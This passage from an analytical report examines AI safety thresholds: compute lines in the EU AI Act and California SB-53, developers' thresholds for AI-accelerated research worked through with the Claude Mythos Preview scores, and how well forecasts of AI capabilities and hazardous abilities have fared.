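The date of a declaration therefore differs from the date the ability arrived. Suppose a developer's measurements are uncertain by w in either direction and ability rises by g a year. If the developer declares as soon as the upper end of its range reaches the threshold, the declaration will come about w/g years before its best estimate gets there. If w equals six months of progress, the declaration comes six months early. Better tests would reduce w and bring the declaration closer to the real crossing.

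Saturated tests have the opposite effect. While models were failing biology knowledge tests, a developer could point to the failures as evidence that they were below the threshold. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, the tests no longer establish an upper limit on their ability, and the developer has to rely on slow and expensive trials with people. Developers are therefore likely to declare a threshold met sooner when scores flatten at the top of a test, whereas someone who reads the flat curve as diminishing returns would expect that declaration later.

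## Safety thresholds written in terms of compute or pace of progress

Cyber and biological thresholds describe what a model can do or how much harm it would add. Other thresholds use compute or the pace of progress, which are easier to measure than hazardous abilities. Laws in Europe and the United States apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI research that depends on how fast AI is improving. Trends in compute and aggregate scores therefore directly help determine whether these thresholds are met.

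### Compute lines in European and American law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the compute of GPT-4. The developer must then evaluate the model and address the risks it finds. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold that September in its law SB-53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses it. The European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 on how to count compute, but did not change the 10²⁵ threshold.

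These laws also give legal weight to developers' own policies. Stelling and colleagues explain that California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The compute threshold determines which developers need a framework, which then sets out the capabilities that matter.

The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) argues that compute correlates with capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. Developers can calculate it before training starts. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about twelve days. Hacking tests and uplift trials can't be run until there is a model to test.

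Heim proposes compute as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. Crossing a compute threshold would trigger notification and evaluations, and the evaluation results would determine the safeguards. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung agree that thresholds for compute, capability and risk have separate functions and can't replace one another.

Diminishing returns make a compute threshold less sensitive to errors in measuring training compute. Based on estimates from Meta's LLaMA models, doubling training compute adds a little under 3 points to the ECI, or about ten weeks of progress at the recent pace. A regulator who misjudges the size of a training run by a factor of two therefore makes only a small error about the model's general ability.

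### What a fixed compute line misses

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She also argued that relying on compute thresholds means overestimating how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 have similar ECI scores, but GPT-4 is above the EU's compute threshold and DeepSeek-V2 is well below it. The problem grows over time, because better training recipes raise ECI scores by very roughly 7 points a year even at constant compute. Over three years, the best score among models below a fixed threshold would rise by about 21 points, roughly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

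Disappointing returns to pretraining have pushed developers towards reinforcement learning, which makes training compute a less reliable guide to capability. Ranking models by FLOP would probably put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is more capable. California's law counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards its total, and the EU's counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a developer can't avoid the threshold just by calling the work something other than pretraining. But it can still build a more capable model with the same amount of counted compute.

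Neither law counts the compute a model uses after release. By Ord's rough conversion, a thousandfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then perform like one trained with 10²⁶ if a user paid for a thousand times more reasoning. This applies only to tasks where longer reasoning helps, such as hacking. A filter based on training compute could therefore miss a model that becomes dangerous only when a user spends heavily on inference.

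A regulator can't easily fix this by moving the threshold. Lowering it to cover efficient models would also cover many harmless ones, and raising it to keep up with the largest training runs would exempt more of the efficient ones. The largest runs may already be far above both thresholds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, speculates that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ FLOP to train Claude Mythos Preview, a hundred times the EU threshold.

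Heim recommends that regulators update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures. California does some of both. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and from 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. The revenue test exempts small companies from those duties, including any that train a very capable model cheaply.

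### Three thresholds for AI research

The thresholds for AI research address a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. This could make every other danger arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. Anterola and colleagues say that modelling the harm directly isn't feasible because nothing like it has happened before, so they compared the wording of the developers' policies.

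| Developer | Required speed of AI progress | Compared with | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | double | the pace expected without significant help from AI | about a year |
| OpenAI | five times | 2024 | "several months" |
| Google DeepMind | "substantially accelerating" | historical rates | not stated |

Anthropic defines a doubled pace of progress as two years of normal progress in one year. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a doubled pace would mean it grows about 81-fold. Anthropic also requires that the automation of research could plausibly account for much of the speed-up. Under its policy, a model can also meet the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

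OpenAI's version refers to an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time such an improvement took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

Twofold and fivefold sound far apart, but Anterola and colleagues show that they can amount to the same extra progress. Let r₀ be the normal progress in a year. At double speed, a year brings 2r₀, which is r₀ more than usual. At five times the normal speed, m months bring

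(5r₀ − r₀) · m/12 = r₀ · m/3

more than usual. The two are equal when m is 3. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold requires twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's.

Anterola and colleagues propose fivefold progress for at least three months as a common minimum. Reaching that pace takes a more capable AI system, so all three developers would already have reason to act by then. But if AI only doubled the pace of progress, it would meet Anthropic's threshold within the first year and could continue for years without reaching this minimum.

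### Calculating the pace for Claude Mythos Preview

The proposed test uses a developer's scores on the ECI. The pace of improvement is

r = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) / (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ),

where Cₙ is the score of the developer's latest record-setting model and tₙ its release date. The subscript n − k refers to an earlier record-setting model, k steps back, and the evaluator chooses the smallest k that leaves at least three months between the two releases. The developer has crossed the threshold if r is at least five times r₀, its baseline pace.

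The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. If it moved forward every year, a developer whose pace rose by 50% a year would always appear to be improving 1.5 times as fast as the baseline, even though after four years it would be improving about five times as fast as at the start.

Anterola and colleagues worked through the example of Claude Mythos Preview, using scores that they read off a chart in Anthropic's system card.

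| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 122 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 152 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 161 |

The first two models came out 357 days apart and differ by 16 points, a baseline of 16.4 points a year. Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, so the comparison uses Opus 4.5 instead. Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.5 and came out 134 days later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the baseline, well above a twofold threshold and well below a fivefold one. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the fivefold threshold.

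### How the result depends on the method

The ratio depends heavily on the baseline. The table applies four baselines to the same 43.6 points a year. The second is from *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which reports the slopes in Anthropic's chart, and the third is from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Baseline | Points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.4 | 2.7 |
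| Anthropic's line up to Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 2.8 |
| Anthropic's line up to Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI's line for all developers before April 2024 | 8 | 5.4 |

The last row mixes two versions of the index, so it doesn't show that Anthropic crossed the fivefold line. Still, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy used 2018 to 2024 as the reference period. Anterola and colleagues note that a longer period gives a more precise trend, but a lower one if progress has sped up since. Mythos Preview would cross the line if the baseline were low enough.

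Small errors in the scores can also change the ratio a lot, because the gap between the models is only 16 points. If Mythos Preview's true score were 2 points lower and Opus 4.5's 2 points higher, the ratio would be 2.0, and with the errors reversed it would be 3.3. Errors of this size are plausible, since Anthropic later gave a range of 156.2 to 162.8 for the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview.

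Developers control the release date. If Anthropic had released the same model seven weeks later, the ratio would have fallen just below 2. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model first became available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know it.

The formula also treats a point between 145 and 161 as equal to one between 122 and 138, which the index can't guarantee.

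### How Anthropic interpreted the jump

Anthropic did its own analysis in the system card for Mythos Preview, using a version of the index that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so the scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its record-setting models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this for three dates and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* traces the low figure to a break at Opus 4.5 and the high one to a break at Opus 4.6, when the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

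Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely.

Most of these ratios are above 2, but Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, because AI had not caused the speed-up. The people responsible for the advances told Anthropic in interviews that they had made them without much help from the models available at the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to show to the public, because the research details are sensitive. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that they were overstated.

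The outcome depended on what Anthropic credited for the scores. If it had credited AI, it would have had strong grounds to declare the threshold crossed. Greenblatt suspected a third cause, a larger or better pretraining run, which would also leave the threshold uncrossed because using more compute doesn't count as automation.

Anthropic's remaining argument addressed its staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic said that research also needs compute for experiments, so a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress. Doubling the pace would take roughly a fortyfold gain.

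Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress about 1.75 times, which is much closer to the threshold. Suppose the pace of progress rises as uᵉ, where u is the productivity gain and e measures how much progress depends on researchers' work as opposed to compute. Anthropic's figures imply an e of about 0.19, and Greenblatt's about 0.40. Doubling the pace would then take a 40-fold productivity gain on Anthropic's figures and a 5.6-fold gain on Greenblatt's.

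The fourfold figure is uncertain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that it came from an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses and a fixed set of answers. METR later suspected that staff had overestimated their gains.

### A jump or a new trend

Anthropic's later system cards treated the April result as a single jump. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was back on the old trend. In June, Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview, a rate of increase of about 14 points a year. Anthropic argued that if the acceleration were compounding, Mythos 5 would have scored further above the old trend than Mythos Preview did, but the two were above it by about the same amount.

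In July, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 on the index, statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend, and Anthropic called the evidence "not conclusive". In September, Anthropic recalculated the whole index and put Claude Mythos 5.1 at 162.0, 2.5 points above Mythos 5. It concluded that the jump had moved the trend line up once without making it steeper.

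A short window can't distinguish a one-time jump from a steeper trend. Suppose a developer normally gains 14 points a year and makes a one-time gain of 6 points. It would appear to be improving 2.2 times as fast as normal over the 134 days in the Mythos example, but 1.4 times as fast over a full year. A longer window gives fewer false alarms, but a real acceleration would take longer to confirm.

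The September card also gives a reason not to read too much into a steady trend. Anthropic wrote that its use of recent models had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", and its threshold compares progress with what would have happened without AI. If human researchers alone would have slowed from 14 points a year to 7 because the easier improvements had run out, and AI kept the pace at 14, the index would show no acceleration even though AI had doubled the pace. This weakens Anthropic's claim in April that if the index doesn't accelerate, it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't speeding up progress. That inference holds only if progress without AI would have continued at its old rate.

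Diminishing returns could therefore hide the acceleration that the threshold is supposed to detect. To measure that acceleration, a developer needs to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, and it can't get that estimate from the index.

### Evidence beyond the index

Anthropic has relied more on its staff's experience than on the index. Its main reason for thinking that Mythos Preview and its successors haven't crossed the threshold is that staff who use the models every day don't find them close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In April, one of 18 staff members surveyed thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The automated research tasks that once supported these judgements no longer help, because recent models beat the best human results on nearly all of them.

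Anthropic has since built CoBench, an internal test that gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. But by September Anthropic had less confidence in its overall judgement than in earlier reports, and it reported early signs of potential acceleration.

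Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on monitoring results that Anthropic has not published. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its policy.

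Anterola and colleagues suggest evidence that could help identify the cause of faster progress, such as whether scores on AI research tasks are rising unusually fast or whether the developer has sharply increased its compute. They also suggest that a pace threshold might make sense whatever the cause, because faster progress makes cyber and biological dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic rejects this version because hiring more people or buying more chips could trigger it without any feedback loop.

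### Why pace thresholds come late

Any measure of pace reflects past progress. Mythos Preview's score reflects the work that went into building it, which only older models could have helped with. Its own effect on research can appear only in the scores of later models. Anterola and colleagues accept this and describe their threshold as conservative.

AI could advance a long way before a speed-up is confirmed. Suppose a new model speeds up AI progress fivefold from the day its developer starts using it. Under the three-month rule, confirmation could come no earlier than three months later, after 15 months' worth of normal progress. With a twofold speed-up and a one-year window, it would come after two years' worth. Anthropic warned in September that its own indicators also lag, and that it would have trouble measuring a very recent acceleration.

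## Forecasting when a threshold will be crossed, and how such forecasts have fared

Tests of capability and pace can show that a threshold has been crossed only after the fact, so a developer that wants its safeguards ready in time needs a forecast. Results on hazard tests are usually scarce, while general benchmark scores go back years. Forecasters therefore often extend the trend in general ability to a future date, then estimate what a model of that ability would score on the hazard test.

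### The two-step method

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, began by fitting a straight line to the general ability of the best models over time:

z = c · x + d,

where x is the release date and z the model's general ability. They then fitted an S-curve from general ability to the score y on the test they wanted to forecast:

y = σ(e · z + f).

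Here σ is the logistic function that the ECI also uses. To forecast a score, one puts a future date into the first equation and the resulting z into the second. To forecast a date, one picks a threshold score y\* and works backwards:

z\* = (ln(y\* / (1 − y\*)) − f) / e, and then x\* = (z\* − d) / c.

Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of general ability: the first principal component of benchmark scores, and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. These ratings, called Elo scores, have no ceiling, but they only have meaning relative to the other models on the site.

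Substituting the first equation into the second gives an S-curve in the release date, the same shape as fitting the test scores to dates directly. The advantage of the two-step method is that it can use more data. The trend can include leading models that haven't been given the hazard test, and the second equation's S-curve can include weaker models that never led. This helps most when a hazard test is new and has few results. But the forecaster has to assume that general ability determines the hazard score, which is close to the third premise of the reassuring argument.

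### A backtest of six methods

Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods to find out which works best. Each predicted the test score from either release date or training compute, and did so directly, through Elo, or through the principal component. They used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

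The table shows the root-mean-square error for the leading models, an average that gives extra weight to large misses, in percentage points.

| Route to the test score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release dates predicted better than compute in both two-step routes, perhaps because they reflect improvements in algorithms as well as larger training runs. The extra step didn't always help, since going from compute through Elo was the worst method. The rankings are also uncertain because each group contained few leading models and some test periods lasted only two months. For the same reasons, the backtest provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts several years ahead.

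How far an 8-point error in a score shifts the forecast date depends on the score. If models improve at the usual 0.55 units a year on the original ECI scale, a score near 50% on a test with a discrimination of 1 rises by about 14 points a year, so an 8-point error equals about seven months of progress. Near 90%, the score rises by only 5 points a year, and the same error equals about 20 months.

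Forecasters also use release dates because there is too little public data to forecast from compute. Costa audited public data on 62 models and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including all those from 2026. None of the 35 open models had a METR time horizon. Only seven models had both figures, too few to establish how the horizon depends on compute. A trend over time already includes the effect of diminishing returns, along with the growth in spending and the better algorithms that have offset it. Extending the trend assumes that they will keep offsetting it to the same degree.

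### Forecasts for the start of 2026

Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo-based method to forecast how AI agents would score on three benchmarks in January 2026. SWE-bench Verified tests software engineering, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a baseline set by human experts gets 1.

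They made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and supporting software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple setup and 62% with the best public one. They forecast that in January 2026 simple setups would score 54% on this benchmark and the best ones 87%. For Cybench, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, they had only lightly elicited results, which gave a forecast of 0.73.

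Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the median forecasts for the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 participants, along with the actual results. AI Digest, which runs public forecasting exercises on AI, organised the survey.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
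| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | no forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | no forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the forecasts. Still, the two-step forecast was far too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected models to match the expert baseline around December 2026, about a year later than models did. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini, when given 32 hours, had already beaten the median human expert across five tasks by May 2025.

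Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out inference compute, which reasoning models were starting to use heavily. That could explain the low forecasts for RE-Bench and Cybench, but not the high one for SWE-bench Verified. Their S-curve for that test rose towards 100%, but the real maximum may have been lower. In Epoch AI's own runs, all the models together had solved only 87% of the problems.

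The actual RE-Bench date fell inside their interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033, but an interval of nearly eight years would be of little use to a developer planning safeguards. All their intervals extended further after the central estimate than before it, as happens when a forecaster divides by an uncertain rate. For example, if a threshold is 8 points away and the trend is 14 points a year, give or take 7, the wait is about 7 months on the central estimate, 5 months at the fast end and 14 at the slow end.

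### When the position of the threshold is uncertain

A simple example shows how much depends on knowing where a threshold lies. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 167, the index rises by 14 points a year, and a model reaches the threshold on a hazard test when its ECI is 175. The hazard test and its threshold are invented, but the trend is the real one. The crossing is then

(175 − 167) / 14 = 0.57 years,

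or about 7 months away. If diminishing returns cut the pace in half, it is 14 months away.

Now suppose that the evaluators aren't sure that 175 is right and think the threshold could lie anywhere from 165 to 185.

| Index level of the threshold | At 14 points a year | At 7 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 165 | already passed | already passed |
| 175 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 185 | 15 months | 31 months |

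At the normal pace, the forecast crossing date ranges from already passed to about 15 months away, depending on where the threshold lies. Halving the pace changes the date less, from 7 months away to 14. A developer that focused on whether progress was slowing could still miss the crossing because it had set the threshold 10 points too high.

Halving the pace of progress doubles the wait, so it adds more time the further away the threshold is. If the threshold were 60 points away, halving the pace would add more than four years. A 10-point error in estimating the threshold, by contrast, shifts the date by about 9 months at the normal pace, whatever the distance. Slowing progress is therefore much more reassuring about distant thresholds than about close ones.

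A range of 20 points can easily arise when the hazard test is hard for current models. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50% on a 100-question test, and that a model with an ECI of 155 scored 5% and one with an ECI of 161 scored 10%. An S-curve through the two results reaches 50% at an ECI of about 179. If the stronger model had answered two more questions correctly, the estimate would fall to 174, and with two fewer it would rise to 190. This difference of four correct answers moves the forecast date by more than a year, because both models are on the flat lower part of the curve, where it is hard to tell how steep the rest will be.

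The scale can change as well. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic's index isn't comparable with Epoch AI's. A threshold at 175 on one therefore need not be at 175 on the other. New versions of a test cause the same problem. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its task suite. Each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. At that rate, a 16-fold increase on the old version corresponds to about a 28-fold increase on the new one, with a 95% interval of 17-fold to 47-fold. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take roughly 31 models measured on both versions, if they were as noisy and as spread out as these seven.

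*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes predicting uplift from public benchmark scores, which would have the same difficulty, but more severely. The number of models with completed human trials must exceed the number of benchmarks in the regression, but the large 2026 laboratory trial produced a single result for a group of models used together.

### Forecasts that expected a slowdown

Extrapolations have mostly been too low when a new source of progress appeared. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a straight line fitted to the best models in September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. A forecast based on the reports of a slowdown two months later would have been less accurate.

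The same paper extended its trend line to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4 units, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. It converted this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The trend of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 ECI points a year. At that rate, the best score would have risen from 150 in August 2025 to roughly 164 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 167, so the projection has been slightly low so far.

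Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the most explicit case for an approaching plateau in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that the curve passed its inflection point, where it stops accelerating and begins to level off, on 6 June 2025.

Later results count against this curve. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which this curve placed in June. In November 2025 the longest horizon METR had measured was 293 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the horizon in June must have been shorter, so the ceiling would be below 586 minutes. By April 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 17 hours, or roughly 1,000 minutes. Measurements that long are unreliable, but the true horizon would have to be more than 40% shorter to fit under the ceiling.

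The S-curve had fitted the existing data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a model with a horizon of two minutes as much influence as one with a horizon of two hours. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon in minutes, so the few most recent models dominated the fit. They acknowledged that the two fits were not directly comparable, and wrote that they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast, only to show how fragile the existing ones were.

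Their argument on that narrower point is good. Early in its rise, a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential one. It falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached, so at a tenth of its final height it is only 10% lower. Errors in measured horizons are often larger than that, so the trend could have a ceiling several times higher than today's horizon without the data showing it.

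Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. Growth looks roughly exponential as long as a new technology takes off while an older one levels off, and it stops looking exponential when no new one arrives. In their fit, the underlying model's curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve would do so in June 2026. Too few of METR's tasks are long enough to show whether the horizon has begun to flatten since then. The ECI kept rising into September, which is some evidence against a sharp slowdown.

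### Forecasts that expected faster progress

Overestimates of progress come mostly from people who already expected it to be rapid. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, finished third in the survey for 2025. In her own review, she found she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from about 2% to 24% a week after she submitted her forecast.

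Staff at the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes very fast progress, had a similar record. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they did well relative to other participants on Cybench, where progress exceeded the survey's median forecast. But Jonas Vollmer, who finished tenth overall, did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench. In each case they had predicted faster progress than occurred.

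These were modest errors on one-year forecasts by people who placed near the top of the survey. Epoch AI found that participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later.

Almost all participants underestimated revenue. The median participant expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even from a better starting figure of about $6.4 billion, the growth rates many participants assumed would have given no more than about $19 billion. Revenue helps pay for compute, so this error is relevant to the reassuring argument's fifth premise, about how fast developers add inputs.

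Cotra now uses the ECI in roughly the same way as the two-step method. For the end of 2026, she forecast a best ECI score of 169 and a longest METR horizon of 24 hours. An ECI of 169 implied a score of about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, but she guessed 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top. The fitted S-curve already includes such a slowdown, so her lower figure in effect assumes that scores on the test will level off sooner than the curve does. By September, the best ECI score was 167, 2 points below her forecast with almost four months left.

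Before 2025, forecasts usually erred by underestimating AI progress. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted results on the MATH benchmark. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva scored about 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters in Steinhardt's contests up to 2023 systematically underestimated progress.

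### Forecasts of hazardous abilities

The survey for 2025 also asked participants to forecast the risk levels that OpenAI would assign to its models. The median participant gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise the cybersecurity risk level from low to medium and a 65% chance that it would do the same for autonomy, and OpenAI did both. The median forecast was 30% for an increase from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, which also happened. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework before the question about it could be resolved.

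One way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, so that 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The three forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26. That is slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are far too few to judge the participants by.

Epoch AI attributes the miss on biological and related risks mainly to participants who doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. It considers them wrong because GPT-5.2 seems to have met OpenAI's definition. The participants misjudged what OpenAI would decide, but it is still unclear whether they also misjudged what the models could do, because OpenAI's first High rating in biology was a precaution and the laboratory trial found no clear effect.

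Among the hazard tests, errors were largest on Cybench and the Virology Capabilities Test. On Cybench, the survey median was 20 points too low. Some participants explained that they expected the tasks to be hard, and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. The two-step forecast did extend a trend and was still 16 points too low, so ignoring the trend can't be the whole explanation.

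The virology forecast was years too late. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) when models would reach various abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test. The median answer was after 2030, as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports. The institute then tested current models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that o3 already matched the top team in April 2025. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that models had probably also reached a second ability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

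The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models matched the top team. Models then matched it, but a later survey of 77 superforecasters and experts by the same institute again found a median risk of 0.3% for 2028. The two groups answered slightly different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people may find a score less alarming after a model achieves it than before.

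The later survey also contains the clearest error in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the institute asked its 77 participants to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they knew them. The table gives the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

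| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Chance can't explain the gap. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 novices in that group would have succeeded, but only four did. Superforecasters came closest on the absolute rates, and virologists, who overestimated how easily novices could do the work, were furthest off. On uplift, virologists were closest and superforecasters furthest off. The virologists' medians imply that models would multiply success by 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. With forecaster groups this small, none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

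The participants lowered their forecasts after seeing the result. They expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77, even though chance alone could easily change the trial's result by three percentage points. They may have anchored on the one result they had, as earlier forecasters anchored on the difficulty of the virology test. A repeat of the same size couldn't reliably distinguish a true success rate of 7% from one of 11%.

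Another forecaster's *AI and Biological Risk*, which gives median dates for several biological thresholds, put meaningful help for novices earlier, in late 2025. The trial was small and used slightly older models, so it doesn't settle whether that forecast was right.

### The direction of the errors

Forecasters mostly expected slower progress than occurred on hazard tests that a model takes alone, and faster progress than occurred in what novices could do with a model's help. Both errors could come from treating a test score as a measure of the ability to complete a whole project. A forecaster who thinks virology is hard for people may expect models to take years to answer questions about it. A forecaster who has seen models answer those questions may expect novices with a model's help to succeed in the laboratory, even though the physical steps hold them back.

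Very little evidence supports this pattern. Fewer than ten hazard forecasts have resolved, and they come from a few studies that share some questions and tests. All of them concern what models could do in 2025, the first full year of reasoning models, so a single change in how developers trained models may have caused several of the errors. Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of resolved forecasts one of the main weaknesses of AI forecasting as a whole.

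Timing also skews the record. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about 13 abilities, and most of their dates fell between 2030 and 2040. So far, only forecasts that were too late could have been proven wrong. If some abilities take until 2050, the forecasts for them will have been too early, but nobody can count those errors until the 2030s at the earliest.
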